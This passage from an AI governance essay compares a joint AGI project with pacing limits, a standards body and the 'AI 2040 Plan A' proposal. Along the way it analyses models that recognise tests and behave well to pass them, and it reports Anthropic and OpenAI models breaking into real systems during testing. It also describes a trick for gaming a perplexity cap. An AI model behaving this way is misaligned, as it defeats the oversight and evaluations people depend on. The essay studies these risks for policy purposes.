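The treaty sets a deadline for permanent arrangements of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but those arrangements could keep access as narrow as it was in the closed phase. The five-year limit matters only if AGI arrives before 2040, and members could disagree about when it has arrived. An expert committee decides if necessary, but the treaty doesn't specify who appoints it. MacAskill's strict definition of AGI would seem to include physical work such as plumbing, so a system that did nearly all intellectual work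 could run for years before the five-year period began.

The treaty also does not provide for a missed deadline. If the temporary rules continued, the United States would gain by delaying, because those rules favour it. A better default would make the leading member give something up. For example, the treaty could forbid larger training runs until the permanent arrangements were in force.

### What other countries get while they wait

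Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise of a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", which the treaty doesn't define. The terms for using the project's models are also unsettled. In MacAskill's main text, this access is cheap and restricted. In the treaty, countries can buy access at an unspecified price, but only to models the project has chosen to release.

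Most of these benefits depend on deployment, because until members vote to release something, there is no service to buy and probably no profit to share. Outsiders would therefore receive the least when the closed phase was strictest, and would have good reason to press for an early release. Members could reduce that pressure by paying countries in good standing a fixed sum from the start, but they would have to find the money before the project earned any.

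Access alone may not help the poorest countries much. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that a body that distributes advanced AI would also need to support education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. They thought this would likely be expensive and doubted that such a body would be an effective way to promote development. A government that offers AI access as compensation for giving up frontier research should budget for this support, or many countries will receive access they can't use.

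### Opening by degrees

The project could open access in stages. It could start by publishing scientific results, then offer tools that each do one kind of task, then sell monitored use of its general system. Later it could give copies to selected companies or states, and finally publish the weights.

| Step | What outsiders get | Can the project undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | Findings, such as the formula of a drug | No, but nobody gets the system that produced them |
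| Narrow tools | AI for one kind of task | Yes, if the project runs the tools itself |
| Monitored use over the internet | Answers from the general system | Yes, by refusing requests |
| Transfer to companies or states | A copy to run themselves | Only if the recipients cooperate |
| Published weights | A copy for anyone who wants one | No |

Publishing the weights is the only step that irreversibly gives everyone the whole system. The project can take the other steps one at a time, watch what happens, and stop or go back if something goes wrong.

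The project could publish some scientific results quickly, such as a cancer drug, but it should be slow to publish training techniques. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same capability from a smaller neural network. MAGIC might develop it for safety, because a smaller network contains less that nobody understands. But outsiders could apply the same method to the largest existing models and make them much more capable.

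Narrow tools are easier to judge because testers know what the tools are for. Hausenloy and colleagues mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of the scientific work MAGIC would extend first. A tool like this gives laboratories much of the benefit of advanced AI, but they can't use it to plan a cyberattack. It won't satisfy members that joined for the larger economic gains from general systems.

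Monitored use is only partly reversible, because the project can't take back what people have already learned. Ho and colleagues point out that widely deployed models may be hard to protect from imitation, since a competitor can train its own model on their answers. Deployment also gives thieves more chances to copy the weights.

A copy of the model is worth more to a state than monitored use because no supplier can switch the copy off. For the same reason, a copy is much riskier for the project to provide. The recipient could agree to inspections and promise to delete the model on request, but nobody could be certain that no other copies existed. Members should require almost as much evidence for a transfer as for publication, particularly if the recipient's security is weaker than their own.

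### What Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026

A small real example of opening access in stages took place between April and June 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access, because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model but announced no plans to sell it.

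About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Over the next nine weeks, they looked for and fixed weaknesses in important software. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on its safeguards, including classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and had testers try to defeat them. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company released the model publicly because it had become more confident in these safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

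On 9 June Anthropic released a successor at two levels of access. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes requests on some topics to a weaker model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists cybersecurity and biology among those topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affects fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes catch harmless requests. Working with the US government, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure operators.

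METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had time for only a preliminary check of Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. With a little further evidence from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

The case shows that a developer can sell most of a model's abilities while reserving the most dangerous ones for defenders. The US government's freeze three days after the release shows that hosted access can be reversed.

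The Mythos Preview case is much weaker evidence about how to end a closed phase for AGI. Anthropic released a newer model with safeguards rather than opening Mythos Preview itself after a successful trial. It had announced no release plans in April, so in June outsiders had no condition to hold it to and had to rely on the company's confidence in its own work. The safeguards dealt with misuse by customers and would do little about a system that resisted its developer's control. Nobody can tell how much harm an earlier release would have done, or whether nine weeks was enough.

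### Whether anyone can check a safety condition

A project that had promised to open once its system was safe would have to publish something like Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the part about misalignment, the company defends a chain of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the harm it expects from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes or their abilities changing suddenly as they grow.

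METR's October review of this part gives reason for caution about relying on such a report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but made no redactions.

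AGI would be too capable for anyone to argue that it was safe because of what it couldn't do. The case for opening access would therefore have to rest on the safeguards and alignment evidence that the reviewers found inadequate.

Some arithmetic shows how much it matters whether a system can recognise a test. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the system is dangerous, and *q* the chance that a dangerous system passes. If safe systems always pass, the chance that a system is dangerous after it passes is

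*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before it is tested. If the tests are good and a dangerous system would pass only 5 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 0.6 percent. If dangerous systems can usually tell that they are being tested and behave well, and so pass 80 percent of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 8 percent. Repeating the same tests barely helps, because a system that recognised them once will probably do so again.

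Specialists can also agree about how dangerous a system is but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the same document, this time with extensive access to unpublished Anthropic data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a treaty tied opening to a threshold like that, whether the project opened would depend on how a dispute like this was resolved.

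Evidence can also arrive late. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work, but the scan missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that one in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June without knowing about it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A joint project should expect similar late discoveries, which is a reason to wait between a successful test and any step it can't undo.

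Whoever sets the standard might later change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned its earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a standard written before anyone has built AGI will probably contain mistakes. But a project under pressure could use the same argument to justify almost any change. A treaty could require the same majority to change the standard as to open access, and apply changes only to systems inspectors have not yet begun to assess.

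The inspectors would need to be more independent than today's evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A treaty could solve the last problem by giving inspectors legal powers. Finding enough inspectors would be harder, because the project would want to hire the same people and no rival laboratory would be training others on comparable systems.

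Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of their evidence about risk, so that outside scientists can judge it for themselves. These scientists would be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company staff from going faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify, so she thinks verification is the wrong place to start. Her advice is good for a joint project but difficult to follow during a closed phase, because a detailed account of how a system fails may also reveal how the project built it. Founders would have to decide in advance which evidence inspectors can publish, before there is an embarrassing result to hide.

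### Ambiguous evidence and a rival six months behind

Suppose the project has built an AGI that passed every test, but inspectors believe a dangerous system would probably have passed too. As in the second case above, they put the chance of danger at 8 percent. Members want the medicines and economic growth they have paid for. Intelligence agencies report that an outsider is six months from building a similar system.

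The four opening conditions would now lead to different outcomes. A strict safety standard would keep access closed, and members would start arguing that the standard was too strict. A vote might well open access. With a fixed date, access would open on that date regardless of the evidence. A rule based on outsiders catching up would open access in six months, even if the inspectors had learned nothing more.

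The project still has six months in which its own choice matters, though some members will argue that delay is pointless because the rival will soon have AGI anyway. Suppose a new kind of test takes three months and would catch 60 percent of the dangerous systems that passed the first tests. Running it would then have about a 4.9 percent chance of preventing a disaster. If the system is safe, which is about 92 percent likely, the delay means losing three months of benefits. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a disaster would be worse than losing about 56 months of benefits, or nearly five years. Anyone who takes loss of control seriously would consider such a disaster far worse than that.

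After six months, waiting protects people less, because the rival's system may pose the same danger. Publishing the weights still wouldn't help, since it would bring every other government, company and criminal group level with the rival. Publishing them earlier would also give the rival the finished system.

How the project should use its lead depends on what the inspectors doubt. If they trust the system but not the safeguards against misuse, the project can give hospitals, software makers and power companies monitored access while it improves those safeguards. If they doubt that people can control the system, even a small number of users is a risk. Staff should then run it only as much as testing requires, and show the rival their evidence of danger, leaving out anything that would help it build faster. If members instead trained a stronger system to stay ahead, they would be racing again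 with a system they couldn't yet vouch for.

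## International limits on AI without a joint project

A rival six months behind is dangerous mainly because no rules limit what it does. Governments and companies could try to limit each other without building AGI together, and a joint project is justified only if it would work better than those limits. The main alternatives proposed in 2026 were agreed limits on how fast companies advance, an American standards body that tests frontier models, and a deal in which the United States and China check each other's developers but let many of them keep building AI. All three keep some of the safety rules but drop the joint project and its monopoly.

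### What the laboratories asked for

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Claude could not yet design its own successor, but Anthropic warned that AI might do so before most institutions were ready. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected to slow its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would do little except change which developer was ahead.

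Anthropic also said that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A closed phase raises the same questions, so dropping the joint project doesn't avoid them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company still understated the barriers to controlling such technology.

OpenAI followed four days later with *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them when necessary. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also made an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals, and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. These positions are consistent if OpenAI believes it can't slow down alone,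 but the statement did nothing to slow the company. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

The laboratory employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of 28 July asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

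The signatories also disagreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The petition is therefore good evidence that many staff want the option of slowing AI research, but it does little to show that they would support any particular use of that option, let alone a project that took over their employers' main business.

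In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Competitors that made such an agreement without government backing might break competition law.

### A limit on perplexity

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until people had become better, by some concrete standard, at understanding and monitoring AI.

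To calculate perplexity, testers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a one in eight chance has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity for new models.

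Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute alone for roughly this reason. But a perplexity limit is harder to enforce against someone who wants to cheat, because inspectors can look for chips and power lines but can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know exists.

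On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* turned the idea into a general principle. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before each increase. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a rising limit can still slow a race if somebody other than the developers decides when to raise it, although OpenAI named no body to do this.

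Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

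Developers could also make the number look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, mention that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose words with a Z make up 0.5 percent of the test text, and a developer trains a model to give them a one in a billion chance instead of one in eight. The loss rises by

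0.005 × (ln 10<sup>9</sup> − ln 8) ≈ 0.09,

which raises the perplexity from 8 to about 8.8, though the model is nearly as useful as before. Testers would notice a trick this crude, but they might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants people to track how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

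Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI. One alternative is to limit work on improving models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that companies then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

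The delay is limited partly because a fixed share of a company's growing compute also grows. If the company in the example immediately cut research to 15 percent of its compute and doubled its total compute every year, its research compute would return to its original level after about 25 months. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let companies relabel research to escape the cap.

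### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes starting with tests set by a US standards body. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and most of its money would probably come from industry. Models that scored below set thresholds on the body's benchmarks would be exempt. Any model above them would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether its weights were open or closed.

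Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Testers would check for dangerous abilities in areas like hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers could not prepare for. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

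This is very different from the CERN-like project he had described in Davos six months earlier. Companies would still build AGI separately, and governments would own none of it. He kept some of the older idea, calling to bring "the best minds together" and hoping the American framework would grow into shared international standards. The smaller plan is much easier to start, since the US government already has a voluntary framework with the same 30-day period.

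The biggest gap in Hassabis's proposal is that models can be dangerous before they reach the pre-release review. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, according to Nolan, so this review would not have covered it. A company could also use an unreleased model for months to build the next one. The proposed body could review models before developers use them heavily inside the company, but Hassabis doesn't propose that, and companies would resist it more than a review before release.

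The part of the plan that could affect the race, the power to coordinate a slowdown, is also the least developed. Hassabis doesn't specify what evidence would justify a slowdown or who would decide. A body that depends on the leading companies for money might hesitate to stop them. It would also have little leverage over a foreign developer that didn't need American customers. A Chinese company whose model failed the tests could publish the weights abroad, and people in the United States could still download them.

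Altman's version gives other countries more reason to cooperate. In July he proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This is closer to Intelsat, which also offered access to those who accepted common rules, but the companies would keep ownership.

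### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed alternative is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation instead of a forecast, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, reads it as an argument for a compute treaty instead of voluntary promises by laboratories.

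*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a plan in which both countries first publicly declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world then temporarily stops new training runs, probably by restricting data centres to running finished models while inspectors check compliance. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules called "Total Research Transparency", which require all frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

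Models then improve quickly in the early 2030s, and by the mid-2030s they are about as capable as the best human experts. At that point, the two governments pause again so that alignment research can catch up. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, researchers would first use independently trained AI systems to monitor each other, while teams constantly tried to defeat these defences. They would then try to make expert-level systems honest and cooperative, and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment. These systems would help develop successors that people could understand better or even prove safe. If that failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

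This resembles the safety rules of a joint project, but the project would try to make AGI safe before anyone had it, while Plan A lets several developers reach roughly that level and stops them before superintelligence. Plan A calls for expert-level systems, arguing that they can do much of the alignment research. Critics who think expert-level AI is already too dangerous would want to stop sooner, as the MIRI agreement does.

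Plan A also relies on inspectors finding nearly all the world's chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, a short news summary, gives a figure of 98.5 percent, with the chips at audited sites, and a timeline of one to two years for developing the verification technology. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of today's 20 million or so frontier chips, about 300,000 would remain hidden. The plan could work without finding them all, because the declared sites would have about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden chips. A training run that took a month on all the declared chips would take about five and a half years on the hidden ones.

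But the hidden project's disadvantage shrinks during a pause. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a secret run that started two years later would take only about seven months. For this reason, the plan includes measures to slow progress in algorithms as well as control chips, and its authors worry about long pauses. They assume governments have about ten years before dangerous systems can run on computers nobody can track.

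### Why Plan A keeps several developers

A single leading project would be easier to inspect than many companies, but Plan A rejects one. It calls for open research, so that companies can't conceal a dangerous discovery and governments can't secretly train a model to be loyal to them. A joint project would have to keep its methods secret to stop outsiders from copying them, so the public would depend on its inspectors. With several developers, a mistake or a bad leader at one also doesn't decide everything, and researchers can try different methods of controlling AI.

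Publishing algorithms could spread dangerous methods. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. One reply was that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. The AI Futures Project also feared that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

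The critic is right that the plan would be in serious trouble if a cheap route to superintelligence existed. But secrecy would also be a poor defence, because thousands of people would know the secret. Another participant, who had helped produce the scenario, preferred slowing progress by restricting the chip supply, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This would avoid policing ideas, but the chip industry would have much more to lose.

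Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, thinks alignment is probably solvable but expects that people will not solve it in time. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a supporter of the plan warns that a badly managed pause could use up political will and a leader's advantage, and could leave more computing power available for a faster intelligence explosion later.

### Giving states a reason to stay

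Dave Friedman objects that verification does not give states a reason to stay in the deal. Inspectors can tell each government that the other is keeping its promises, but a government that would gain by leaving will still want to leave.

The RAND game from earlier shows when he is right. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a country gets 6 if both sides hold back, 7 if it accelerates alone and 5 if both accelerate. Let *q* be the chance that a country that leaves gets the full benefit of accelerating alone because its rival responds too late. Leaving pays if

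7*q* + 5(1 − *q*) > 6,

which simplifies to *q* > 0.5. Verification helps by giving the rival an earlier warning, which lowers *q*, but a warning is useful only if the rival can do something about it. If both governments thought the shared danger of racing was three times as large, a country accelerating alone would get only 5, and neither would want to leave whatever the value of *q*.

Plan A tries to lower *q* by putting each side's newest computers where the other side can reach them. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the new hardware, so neither can use it to race ahead. This updates the "strategic balance" of the Acheson-Lilienthal report and addresses the danger of computing power building up during a pause. But each government would have to accept that a rival could destroy very expensive hardware, and a leader who feared an attack might hide or move the computers first. The plan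 also adds a penalty for leaving the deal but no new benefit for staying in it.

A joint project has an advantage because members that share the benefits of AGI have less to gain from racing. Under Plan A, the leading countries could likewise share profits or computing power without merging their laboratories.

### How the alternatives compare with a joint project

| | Limits on pace | Standards body | Plan A | Joint project |
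|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Slower, if companies don't game the measure | Continues unless the body coordinates a slowdown | Slower while the deal lasts | Ends among members, but outsiders must also stop |
| Proliferation | Later, because new capabilities arrive later | Fewer dangerous releases in the US market | Methods public, chips under inspection | Methods and weights secret at first |
| Concentration of power | Leading companies stay in front | Leading companies stay in front and fund their regulator | Several developers in rival countries | One project has the strongest systems |
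| Feasibility | Companies could start now, with weak checks | Close to current US practice | Needs a US-China deal and new verification technology | Needs all that, plus shared control and very strong security |

The feasible plans do the least to address a race between governments. Companies could publish audited figures on their research compute within months, and a standards body could grow out of existing American tests, but neither measure would bind China. That limitation matters less if the race is mainly between American companies, as Rendall and colleagues suggest. In that case, these modest plans could provide many of the benefits expected of a joint project.

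If governments are racing too, Plan A is the joint project's closest competitor. Both need the United States and China to accept inspectors, so a joint project is no more practical than Plan A when trust is low. A joint project would offer better control over who learns the methods, and perhaps a better way to share the benefits. Plan A would have large advantages for rivals, because it would avoid creating one organisation that everyone else has to trust, and the two countries wouldn't have to agree on a director, a voting rule and the values of a single system.

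A joint project among allies would be easier to agree on than Plan A because it could start without China, but for the same reason it might not slow the race that matters most. It would do more for the allies, who would have seats on its board, than a deal between the United States and China that left them to follow.

### Whether one could lead to another

Governments could start with one plan and move to another later. Larsen and Dean admit that their cap on research compute would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want to use the year it gains to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement. Audited disclosures would help with either of these or a joint project, because all three depend on knowing what developers do with their chips. A standards body could also train the testers a joint project would need to judge its own systems.

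A modest plan can also make a stronger one less likely. Voters and officials might think a limit had dealt with the problem, even if companies could easily get around it. Leading companies might support a weak standards body partly to prevent a treaty. Governments could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make the first plan inadequate and what they would then do. For example, they could count the plan as inadequate if AI took over a set share of research before monitoring had reached an agreed standard.

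The order of the two approaches matters most for secrecy, because published algorithms cannot be made secret again. A joint project that began in secret could publish its methods later and become more like Plan A. Governments that began with Plan A could still merge their laboratories, but the merged project would have to rely on controlling chips to keep others from building AGI. This is a reason to settle the question of openness before research resumes. Chip declarations, audits and shared tests can start before that decision.
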